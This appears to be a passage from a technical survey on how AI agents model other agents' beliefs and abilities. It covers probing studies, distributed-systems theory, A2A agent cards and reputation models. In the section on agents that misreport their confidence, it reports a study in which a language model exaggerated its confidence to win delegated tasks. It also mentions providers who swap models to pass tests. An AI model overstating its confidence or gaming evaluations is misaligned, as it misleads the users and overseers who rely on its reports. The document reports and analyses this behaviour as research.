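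An inaccurate forecast does not always lower a seeker's payoff, because every forecast above one half leads to the same move. If the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.55, a seeker that puts the probability at 0.95 still makes the best choice.

In live play, an opponent's complexity mattered more than a model's size. Qwen2.5 72B earned 48 of a possible 50 points in one set of matches against the program that repeats winning moves. Against the order-2 reasoner, it lost 13 points per match as seeker and 16 as hider. Choosing moves by coin toss would have averaged zero points, so the reasoner was predicting the model, and the model's attempts to adapt increased its losses. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost less, 5 points as seeker and 11 as hider.

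Xie and colleagues also had models write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's payoff against the order-2 reasoner by 9 points per match when it was hiding, but made no clear difference when it was seeking. The same steps cut Qwen2.5 32B's payoff against the program that repeats winning moves by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. When Qwen2.5 7B was seeking, its stated best reply was consistent with its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, so it often showed literal theory of mind without functional theory of mind within a single answer.

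Training improved the model's play but did not make its beliefs accurate. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples of good replies, its payoff as seeker against the order-2 reasoner rose from −13.5 to 2.3. A version trained to write out the intermediate steps also played better, but its estimates of the opponents' beliefs were less accurate than always answering 0.5.

GPT-5.4 then read recorded matches, so its answers couldn't affect what happened next. When it had the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the arithmetic. When it wasn't told the rules or the type of opponent, its estimates of the opponent's belief were typically off by about 0.16, whereas always answering 0.5 would have been off by about 0.11. A separate predictor, which had been trained on similar matches, saw the same moves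 and had about a third of GPT-5.4's squared error in forecasting the opponent, so the moves did contain usable information.

GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of what the opponent expected. When the researchers replaced that estimate with the opponent's actual belief, it chose the best move in 52 (96.3%). Shuffled beliefs did not have this effect, so the improvement came from having the correct belief, not merely from having a number to work with.

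This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 mainly had difficulty inferring the belief, but weaker evidence that it can use beliefs in general. In hide-and-seek, the best move in either role is the one the opponent doesn't expect, so a model can use the true belief by following a simple rule. It is harder for a seller to choose a price based on the belief that the manufacturer has a cheaper offer. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches.

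Being told what kind of opponent it faces also helps a model. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to forecast opponents' moves, and its forecasts were accurate when it was told the opponent's type and settings. Without that information, its squared error was more than four times as large. Omitting the information half the time during training reduced that error by about a third, but forecasts for the simplest recursive opponent got worse. These results fit Konishi and colleagues' finding that negotiators did better when a separate Bayesian tracker estimated preferences than when the language model did. A designer who can list the likely types of seller would probably do better to infer the type outside the model and give the model the result.

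### Beliefs that models hold but don't state

GPT-5.4's written estimates might understate what the model has worked out. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for unstated beliefs inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues took the hidden state *h* from the point just before the model chose its action and fed it to a linear probe, a very simple predictor of the form

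*f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*.

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The researchers chose the weights *W* and constants *b* by training the probe on games in which they knew the hidden fact, such as how often the opponent plays A. They then tested the probe on new games. They left the language model unchanged and, for comparison, asked it the same question in words.

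The researchers used repeated two-action games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models answered without this practice.

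The internal beliefs were also fragile. The models sometimes had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced. When the prompt stated each type's strategy, probes of the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different strategies in red and blue rounds, and was sometimes close to chance when the models had to derive the strategies from the types' payoffs.

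The internal beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. If one type plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with 0.63, then by Bayes' rule each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, in any round. In early rounds, the beliefs moved by roughly the right amount. By round 10 of the two-action games, the changes were too small, and their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. A planning agent with this weakness would respond properly to a seller's first concessions but underreact to later ones.

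### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues next calculated what each model would have earned by making the best reply to its own internal belief. Suppose playing A earns the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns it 3 and 5 respectively. If the model believes that the opponent plays A with probability 0.3, then the expected value of A is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points and that of B is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4, so its best reply is B.

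Choosing this way would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and best replies to the belief that the probe found would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. The models would also have gained by making the best replies to the beliefs they stated in words, so the problem wasn't only that they left good information out of their stated beliefs.

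Llama's preference for the letter A was part of the cause. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter rather than the position in the list. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5.4 did benefit from being given beliefs in hide-and-seek, but it is a stronger model, it received the true belief rather than an estimate, and the game needed almost no calculation.

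The 95% figure also comes from models told to reply with only a single letter, so they could not compare payoffs in their answers. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed with two actions, then reopened with three.

### What a linear probe can show

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state at the moment of choice can extract information about the hidden fact. Sobotka and colleagues point out that the model's later components begin by computing weighted sums of the same state, so they could extract this information too. The probe doesn't show that they use it.

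Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models use the beliefs that a probe finds in their hidden states. They added the probe's weights to the hidden state to push it towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those expected under the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. With gpt-oss in poker, the rate was about chance. So the beliefs have some influence on actions, but either the connection is weak or the probe captures only part of what the model relies on.

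A probe may also do the inference itself. If the hidden state only records the opponent's past moves, the probe, which is a weighted sum, can count them and produce an estimate that the model never made. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor directly on the observable history. It did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the probe's success there must depend on something the model computed. But it did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting moves.

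The 95% figure depends on that estimate. It is therefore strong evidence that these models play worse than a program that counts the opponent's moves and calculates the best reply, as Riemer and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors, but much weaker evidence that they have a sophisticated understanding of the opponent that they fail to use.

A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing, since the model might store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Sobotka and colleagues tried a more flexible probe for the opponent's type, and its accuracy fell in the same way as the task became harder. This makes it more likely that the models had failed to work out the type.

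### Theory of mind or learned patterns?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as a person would, and others ask whether it also uses the same mental process to do so. A model could infer the same mental state by a different process.

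People who credit language models with theory of mind mostly rely on the models' answers to test questions. According to Hu and colleagues, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In other studies, GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding indirect requests and misdirection, and outperformed them on questions with six levels of nested beliefs. GPT-5's success in Slater and colleagues' building is probably stronger evidence, because a program generated the goals and the model had to find a sequence of actions that would produce the right beliefs. That is harder to do by recalling a familiar story.

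Sceptics point to failures when a test is changed in ways that should leave the right answer the same or change it obviously. In one standard test, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the right answer is that the character expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, so the right answer becomes popcorn. Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote the review with two others, showed that models could fail after small changes of this kind. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wide set of tasks and attributed the models' earlier successes to shallow shortcuts. More recent models still show signs of this weakness. GPT-5 beat people overall in Slater and colleagues' test, but its success rate varied more than theirs between a hospital, a hotel and a wedding, although the underlying problems were the same.

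Hu and colleagues illustrate the sceptics' worry with the mirror test. Animals that touch a red dot on their own forehead after seeing it in a mirror seem to recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test without recognising anything, but this wouldn't show that the test is invalid for animals. Companies can accidentally produce a similar result by training new models on published test questions, which raises scores without changing the underlying computation.

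A model's failure on these tests is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues warn that an altered puzzle may demand general reasoning as well as theory of mind, so a model that gets it wrong may be failing at the reasoning instead. Juneja and colleagues' agents also had to ration messages and plan routes through a house. Sharing all the private information removed much of that difficulty as well as the need to model partners.

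Whether a model's skill carries over to a seller it hasn't met matters more to the planning agent than whether the model reasons as people do. A learned pattern may work in routine bargaining but fail when a seller's circumstances are unusual. Payoffs in a single game can't distinguish a player that tracks beliefs from one that only follows patterns, as hide-and-seek showed. Xie and colleagues propose matching opponents so that their moves and rewards look alike at first, then giving the model feedback that should lead the two kinds of player to choose differently.

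## How do distributed systems record what other agents can do?

Besides knowing what B wants, the planning agent needs some record of B's abilities to tell whether B can summarise an indemnity clause. Engineers were designing such records for distributed systems long before language models existed. In a distributed system, programs called processes run on separate computers and cooperate by sending messages. A process may need to represent whether another process is running, what that process knows, what it can do and whether it may send false messages.

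### Whether another agent is running

If the planning agent sends the contract to A and hears nothing for ten minutes, A may have crashed or may still be reading. When there is no limit on how long a message or a computation can take, the planning agent cannot tell which from the silence, however long it lasts. In such a system, no deterministic method can guarantee that processes reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace this well-known impossibility result to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a slow one.

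Their remedy is a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong. In a typical design, A sends an "alive" message at regular intervals. If none arrives for 60 seconds, the planning agent's detector adds A to the list. If a message then arrives at 90 seconds, the detector removes A and waits longer for its messages in future.

Chandra and Toueg judge a detector by its completeness, meaning that it eventually suspects every crashed process, and its accuracy, which limits how often it suspects processes that are still running. They show that even if a detector never stops making mistakes, the processes can reach a decision as long as most of them keep working and there is eventually one working process that none of the others suspects. With a worse detector, the processes may never decide, but they won't reach conflicting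 decisions.

An "alive" message is evidence only that A is running. A could send one every ten seconds while writing a useless summary.

### What another agent knows

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a process as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every possible history of the system that would look the same to that process. Once the planning agent gets B's acknowledgement of the contract, it knows that B received the contract, assuming that B never acknowledges a file it hasn't received. But the planning agent can't learn that B summarises contracts well from B's claim to do so, because an incompetent B could make the same claim.

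Groups can have several levels of knowledge. Write *Eφ* for "everyone in the group knows *φ*" and *E*²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*". A fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level:

*Cφ* = *Eφ* and *E*²*φ* and *E*³*φ* and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the difficulty of reaching common knowledge with two generals on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured. The first general sends "attack at dawn". The second receives it, but the first doesn't know that, so the second sends an acknowledgement. Now the second doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing.

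No number of messages is enough to guarantee a coordinated attack. Suppose some plan worked, and take the version that needs the fewest deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the recipient must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needed the fewest deliveries. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication can't create common knowledge when messages may be lost.

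The manufacturer would have this problem if it wanted to cancel its old supply contract at the exact moment the new supplier committed. Practical systems use a weaker guarantee, such as one that both parties will act within a certain time of each other. The manufacturer could sign the new contract first, then cancel the old one and pay for a short overlap.

### Whether another agent may send false messages

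A faulty process may also send different information to different recipients. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Suppose the planning agent tells A to review the March draft of a contract, and B then tells A that the planning agent told B to review the April draft. Either B is lying or the planning agent gave conflicting instructions. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which is true.

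Lamport and colleagues wanted a procedure that guarantees that all honest recipients follow the same order, and that they follow the sender's order if the sender is honest. No procedure can guarantee both with three participants and one liar. Coping with *m* liars requires at least 3*m* + 1 participants. With four participants and one liar, each recipient can pass on the order it received to the other two and follow the majority. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because B can no longer invent an order from the planning agent.

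This theory is less useful against bad summaries. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) calls a fluent wrong answer that gives no sign of doubt "confident-wrong". Such an answer counts as a Byzantine fault, but the usual defence relies on most participants being right, and agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs. The planning agent needs to know how likely an answer is to be right, and a theory that divides agents into honest and faulty ones does not represent that probability.

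### The contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an early way for processes to find out what others could do. A process that has a task acts as its manager and announces it. Other processes bid, and the manager awards the task to one or more of them, which become contractors. Any process can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another, and a contractor can split its task and announce the parts.

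Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25, a manager, can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, limits bidding to nodes with a sensor in area A, and sets a deadline. Each bid must give the bidder's position and the name and type of its sensors. Sensor nodes may receive announcements from several managers, and each bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. Node 42 replies with its position and three sensors, S1, S2 and T1. Node 25 chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable variety of sensors, and awards node 42 a contract to use S1 and S2.

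A bid covers only the abilities that matter for one task, so nobody has to maintain a full description of every node. Managers can use past replies to address later announcements to specific nodes, or to award a task without inviting bids. If no node bids, a manager can ask why, then wait if the nodes are busy or relax its requirements if they are all ineligible. When the network is overloaded, an idle node can advertise its own abilities in a message with an expiry time.

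No step in the contract net checks whether a bid is true. That was reasonable in Smith's network, where every node worked on the same problem and either had a certain sensor or didn't. But B has its own principal, and its skill at summarising contracts is a matter of degree. If the planning agent ran a contract net among A, B and a hundred others, the award might go to the agent that exaggerated most.

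### Acquaintances, matchmakers and service descriptions

Other systems kept lasting records. In the late 1980s, MACE, a software environment for building groups of agents, gave each agent models of its acquaintances, the other agents it dealt with. These models could include an acquaintance's role, skills, goals and plans. ARCHON, a European project that began soon afterwards, added such models to existing industrial programs, including some that diagnosed faults in a Spanish electricity network. An agent could look up which acquaintance could supply information it lacked, or which one could use a result it had just produced.

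Acquaintance models suit a small group whose designers know every member. If each agent keeps a model of every other, 10 agents need 90 models and 1,000 agents need 999,000. Researchers in the 1990s therefore moved the records to intermediaries. A matchmaker works like a telephone directory. Providers register their skills, and an agent that needs help gets a list of names and contacts one directly. A broker passes on the request and returns the answer, so the two sides have no direct contact. This hides the manufacturer's identity from B and lets the broker spread work among providers, but no requests get through if the broker fails. The planning agent would also have to trust the broker's choice without seeing the alternatives.

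A matchmaker has to recognise that a service described as "summarises liability clauses" may be able to help with indemnities. OWL-S, a language for describing web services that researchers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, was meant to let programs find such matches by logical inference. Its descriptions covered what a service did, how it worked and how to call it. They could state the inputs a service needed, the conditions that had to be met first and its effects. Programs could reason about these using an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records, for example, that an indemnity clause is a kind of liability clause.

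Mittal argues that such languages failed to spread because they demanded too much formality. Someone had to write the definitions, and a provider gained little from using them until its customers' software used them too. Even a perfect OWL-S description would have been the provider's own account of its service, and specifying that the output was a correct summary would not have ensured that it was.

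### What an agent card contains

Language models removed much of the need for formal vocabularies, because they can match a request to a description in ordinary language. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, uses this ability. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. The planning agent sees B's agent card, a small file that B's provider usually publishes at a standard location on its website. It never sees B's model, memory, tools or plans, because the protocol treats the other agent as opaque.

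Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, defines the fields of the card. The table gives examples of what B's provider might enter.

| Field | Required? | Example for B |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Yes | "Contract Reader", which summarises commercial contracts |
| Version | Yes | 2.1.0 |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Addresses where callers can reach B, in order of preference, with the protocol for each |
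| Capabilities | Yes | Whether B can stream partial results, send notifications or show a fuller card to authenticated callers, and any extensions it supports |
| Default input and output formats | Yes | PDF in, plain text out |
| Skills | Yes | "Summarise indemnity clauses" |
| Provider | No | The company's name and website |
| Security schemes and requirements | No | How a caller must prove its identity |
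| Signatures | No | Digital signatures on the card |
| Documentation and icon | No | Links to a manual and a logo |

Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords. The provider can add sample requests and can override the card's formats and security requirements for that skill. Ghumare notes that other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work, so the sample requests serve more to attract work than to explain how to use the skill.

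The "capabilities" field covers features of the protocol, not B's competence, and callers can easily check it. If a card doesn't list notifications and a caller asks for them, the agent must return a specific error. A2A also standardises reports on a task's progress, such as "working", "failed" or "input required". There is no equivalent check for skills. Google Cloud describes them as behaviours that "the agent is likely to succeed at", but no field records how likely success is.

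The card also has no standard field for the conditions under which B does well, the evidence for its claims or the claims' expiry date. The version number describes the agent, and its definition doesn't require the provider to change it after replacing the underlying language model. A signature shows who issued the card but doesn't show whether its contents are true. Mittal finds the same gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools.

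Providers could fill the gaps without changing A2A, since a card may declare extensions with their own data. Mittal proposes a fuller description of each skill. For example, B's provider might claim that version 3.2 of its model has a success rate of 0.91 on a named test of a stated size and date. The claim might be valid for 30 days and warn that accuracy is lower beyond about 8,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). An eighty-page contract would be several times longer than that limit, so the planning agent would see that the 0.91 didn't apply to its task.

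### The market for lemons

B's provider could also invent the 0.91. Mittal argues that unverified claims lead to what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. In Akerlof's example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, average quality falls and buyers offer still less.

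Mittal's version has reliable providers, which give correct answers 92% of the time in his simulation, and unreliable ones, which do so 55% of the time. If half are reliable, a caller that can see only their claims expects a 73.5% success rate from any of them and pays accordingly. A provider that has spent money on a better model and careful testing earns no more than one that hasn't. Each provider therefore does better by saving the money, and the market's success rate ends up at 55%. Reliable providers can't stand out by wording their claims better, because unreliable ones can copy any claim that attracts more work.

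Economists know several remedies, and Mittal concentrates on making false claims expensive. The planning agent could send B a contract for which it already has a correct summary. Or an independent tester could run a public benchmark and sign a record of it that others can reproduce. Let *g* be the extra income from passing as reliable. Suppose that earning a credential costs a reliable provider *h*, and an unreliable one *h* + *c*. Mittal proves that honest claims are an equilibrium if

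*h* ≤ *g* and *h* + *c* > *g*.

Keeping up an exaggerated claim of ability must cost an agent more than the claim earns, while proving a real ability must cost less. If a reputation for accuracy is worth €40 per contract and a good agent can prove its ability for €5, faking the same proof must cost a bad agent more than €40. That cost includes the future work it would lose if exposed, unless its provider can cheaply return under a new name by buying another web domain.

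Mittal reports no measurements of a live system. In his simulation, overclaiming falls sharply once providers lose more from it than they gain, as the proofs predict. But he set the providers' reliability himself and used no language models. The argument therefore depends on its assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The collapse requires that callers learn about quality only from claims. But the planning agent can check a dozen clauses against the original, and the manufacturer can demand a refund or sue. These checks are imperfect, but they give reliable providers some reward. The collapse also requires that providers can save money by becoming less reliable. If providers are already reliable and the average price is enough to keep them in the market, Mittal's own analysis predicts that they will stay and that quality will settle at the average instead of the worst level. His argument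 is strongest when strangers deal with each other only once, on work that is hard to check.

Another assumption is that providers know how reliable they are and choose their claims strategically. Yet Mittal describes the typical overclaim as an honest report of a mistaken belief. A penalty for lying won't deter a provider that believes its agent is excellent. Tests still help, but they do so by correcting what the provider and the caller believe, not by changing the incentive to lie.

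The remedy also requires tests to be harder for bad agents to pass than for good ones. A provider can undermine this by using an expensive model whenever it suspects a test and a cheap one for ordinary work, much as Tian's reseller switched models after four turns. It would then pay for only a few expensive answers to fake the proof. Test contracts must therefore look like real ones and continue after B has won the work. Mittal concedes that where nobody can build a credible test, or providers can change identity freely, the problem may have no protocol-level solution.

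### How errors add up along a chain

Unreliable claims do more damage when agents delegate to one another. Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that asks A to extract a contract's obligations. A asks B to summarise the clauses, and B asks a third agent, C, to resolve the cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is

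0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

The independence of these agents' errors is only an assumption. If all three failed on the same contracts, perhaps because they ran on the same model, all of them would be right 85% of the time. If their failures never coincided, the figure would be 1 − 3 × 0.15, or 55%. Mittal recommends planning around this worst case because the true figure can't be lower, however the errors are related. All these figures assume that any agent's error makes the final answer wrong. In practice, A might notice that B's summary contradicts the obligations A extracted, or an error might concern a clause that doesn't matter.

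Checking each step also helps. If a check catches and corrects half of each agent's errors, each step succeeds 92.5% of the time, and the chain succeeds 79% of the time if errors are independent. But the planning agent can't calculate these figures without success rates for A, B and C, which their cards don't include.

### Agents that misreport their confidence

The planning agent could ask B how confident it is about this particular contract instead of relying on B's card. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when the answer affects whether an agent gets the job. In the game, an agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. Doing it herself is more expensive but always works. The agent earns a fee for every delegated task, even if it fails.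 The user sees the result only if she delegates, and she doesn't know how honest or able the agent is.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure after a high report on bad luck. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so would not damage its reputation.

They next put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't exaggerate through ignorance. They tried 100 combinations of the user's opinion of the agent and the relative weight of present and future fees. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of tasks it would probably fail. It was more cautious than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, it exaggerated only 72%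 of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

The model also exaggerated on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When researchers asked for its confidence outside the game, it averaged 82%, while its accuracy was 73%. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Roughly half of the model's overconfidence was therefore unintentional error and half came from the incentive to win work, which suggests that Mittal's problem has both causes. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 87% to 74% in the game.

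Arghal and colleagues calculated that, given the model's behaviour in the first experiment, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. The users in these calculations follow mathematical rules, so the figure doesn't measure what people or real planning agents lose. It also reflects a fee paid regardless of results. If the manufacturer paid B only for summaries that passed a later check, B would have less reason to exaggerate.

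Even a user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated would still incur 71% of the loss. Suppose half of all contracts are hard for B, and B reports as the model did. About 36% of its high reports would then concern hard contracts, and the planning agent couldn't tell which. But about 96% of its low reports would concern hard contracts, so the planning agent could still act on B's low reports, though it would learn little from the high ones.

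## How can trust be calculated from evidence?

B's past results are better evidence of its ability than its reports of confidence. Suppose the planning agent has hired A to summarize ten contracts and B to summarize two, and a lawyer has checked every summary against its contract. Eight of A's summaries were right, and so were both of B's. The planning agent can turn these counts into a probability, but researchers disagree about whether trust is anything more than that probability.

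### A probability or a set of beliefs

According to the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988, quoted by Castelfranchi and Falcone), calling someone trustworthy means believing that the probability they will do something helpful, or at least harmless, is high enough to consider cooperating with them. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) adapts this definition for software. An agent's trust in a partner is its estimate of the probability that the partner will do what it agreed to do, and the agent learns this mainly from how earlier agreements turned out.

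Castelfranchi and Falcone instead build the estimate from separate beliefs. Besides the partner's ability and willingness, their full formula includes opportunity:

trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

Opportunity is how sure the planning agent is that circumstances will let B do the job. Willingness is itself the product of how sure the agent is that B intends to do the job and how sure it is that B will persist. An earlier paper, Falcone's *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), proposed using a degree of trust built from such beliefs to decide whether to delegate.

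The two views lead to different decisions after a failure. If A omitted a clause because the scan was illegible, an agent that only counts outcomes would hire A less often, while one that considers opportunity separately would keep its opinion of A. Before there are any outcomes, an agent that only counts them has no reason to prefer one newcomer to another, but an agent that reasons about willingness would be wary of a newcomer that earns a commission from the supplier.

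The product has weaknesses too. It treats the beliefs as independent, although an agent that finds a task difficult may also be more likely to give up on it. It also doesn't show how to learn the beliefs from a record of results. A sensible planning agent would combine the two approaches by counting outcomes and noting the cause of each failure where it can.

### The beta estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a standard result in statistics to turn counts of successes and failures into a probability. Let *p* be B's unknown success rate. The planning agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A success rate of *p* would produce a given sequence of *r* successes and *s* failures with probability *pʳ*(1 − *p*)*ˢ*, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of *p* after the agent observes that sequence is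 proportional to the same expression. This is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1.

The probability that the next contract succeeds is the mean of this distribution:

∫ *p* · *pʳ*(1 − *p*)*ˢ* d*p* / ∫ *pʳ*(1 − *p*)*ˢ* d*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result follows because the integral of *pᵃ*(1 − *p*)*ᵇ* over that range is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)! for whole numbers *a* and *b*. In effect, the planning agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so its estimate for a partner with no record is 0.5.

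A's estimate is 9/12 and B's is 3/4, so both are 0.75. But the planning agent knows much less about B. If *m* is the mean, the standard deviation of the distribution is

√[ *m*(1 − *m*) / (*r* + *s* + 3) ],

which is about 0.12 for A and 0.19 for B.

Teacy and colleagues measure confidence as the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. With a distance of 0.2, the planning agent's confidence is 0.92 for A and 0.69 for B. If the agent requires a confidence of 0.8, it can use its own record of A but should ask other agents about B.

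The difference in confidence doesn't matter if the planning agent needs only one more summary, since both agents have the same chance of getting it right. It matters if there will be many more contracts, because two more results could change the estimate for B a great deal, and B may turn out to be much better than A.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the planning agent chooses A, so the summary has a 0.25 probability of being wrong. A check that costs 1 unit of money would catch any error and prevent the whole loss. If an uncaught error costs 10, skipping the check loses 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If an uncaught error costs 2, skipping the check loses 0.5 on average, so the planning agent should accept the summary unchecked.

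In general, a perfect check pays for itself when

*c* < *qL*,

where *c* is the cost of the check, *q* the probability of failure and *L* the loss from an uncaught failure. Here the break-even loss is 4. If the check catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the right-hand side becomes *dqL*. A check that catches 30% of errors would save only 0.75 on average even when an error costs 10, so it would not be worth 1.

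This rule leaves out what the planning agent learns from a check. If nobody compares the summary with the contract, the missing clause on page 61 may go unnoticed for years, and the planning agent may meanwhile record a success. The agent should therefore check new partners more often than the rule suggests, and it shouldn't count an unchecked summary as a success just because nobody has complained.

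### Discounting unreliable witnesses

The planning agent can also ask witnesses, meaning other agents that have dealt with B. If they all report truthfully and B treats every customer alike, the planning agent can add their counts to its own. Teacy and colleagues propose a method called TRAVOS for cases where these conditions may not hold. With TRAVOS, the planning agent judges each witness by how well its earlier reports matched what the planning agent later saw for itself.

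Suppose a witness reports 89 successes and 9 failures for B. The calculation then has four steps.

1. The planning agent converts the report into a beta estimate, 90/100 = 0.9. This falls in the highest of five equal ranges, from 0.8 to 1.
2. It finds the earlier occasions when this witness gave an estimate in the same range and the planning agent then hired the partner in question. Suppose there were seven, with six successes and one failure.
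3. It calculates the witness's accuracy, *ρ*, which is the probability that the true success rate on such occasions lies between 0.8 and 1. A beta distribution for six successes and one failure gives *ρ* ≈ 0.5.
4. It moves the report towards complete ignorance. The adjusted mean is 0.5 + *ρ*(0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.7. It widens the standard deviation by the same rule, then works out which counts would produce the adjusted distribution.

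After these steps, the 98 reported contracts count as only about 4 successes and 1.2 failures. Added to the planning agent's own two successes, they give an estimate of 0.76 for B, compared with 0.90 if the planning agent had accepted the report in full. The same report from a witness with no history, which has an accuracy of 0.2, would count as about 0.9 successes and 0.4 failures, so a witness gains little by inventing a large number of successful contracts.

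TRAVOS pools a witness's reports about different partners. This is a problem if B serves most customers well and hides clauses only in contracts from one supplier. A witness could be honest and have an excellent record with the planning agent but still give a misleading report because it never dealt with that supplier.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, combine four sources of evidence: the agent's own experience, rules about the partner's role, reports from witnesses, and references that the partner collects from past customers and presents itself. Ratings run from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The overall trust value is a weighted average,

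*T* = Σ *Wₖ* *ρₖ* *Tₖ* / Σ *Wₖ* *ρₖ*,

where *Tₖ* is the rating from source *k*, *ρₖ* is its reliability and *Wₖ* is the importance that the user gives to that kind of source. For rules, the user also sets the reliability. For the other sources, the reliability rises with the number of ratings, up to a chosen maximum, and falls if the ratings disagree.

The table shows what the planning agent might have for B, with full reliability requiring ten ratings that agree.

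| Source | Evidence | Rating | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | Ratings of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Rule about roles | Ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| Witnesses | Ten ratings that differ from their average by 0.4 on average | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| B's references | Five perfect ratings | 1.0 | 0.50 |

If all four sources are equally important, B's overall trust value is 0.23. Without the references it would be −0.07. Huynh and colleagues expect a partner to show only its best references, so they warn that references may exaggerate its ability. The formula doesn't correct for this, and even gives perfect ratings extra weight because they agree, so the user has to give references less importance. But references are often available when nothing else is, such as when the planning agent has just entered a market and knows no witnesses.

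In a simulated market with 100 providers, agents that used FIRE gained about 40% more than agents that used SPORAS, an earlier reputation model that doesn't separate an agent's own experience from other customers' ratings. Agents that chose providers at random did worst. Huynh and colleagues say FIRE beat SPORAS because it gives more weight to an agent's own experience. Quality in their market depended on the distance between provider and customer, so an agent's own experience was necessarily more relevant than other customers'. Every agent rated honestly, so the result doesn't show how well FIRE handles dishonest ratings.

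### Propagating trust through a network

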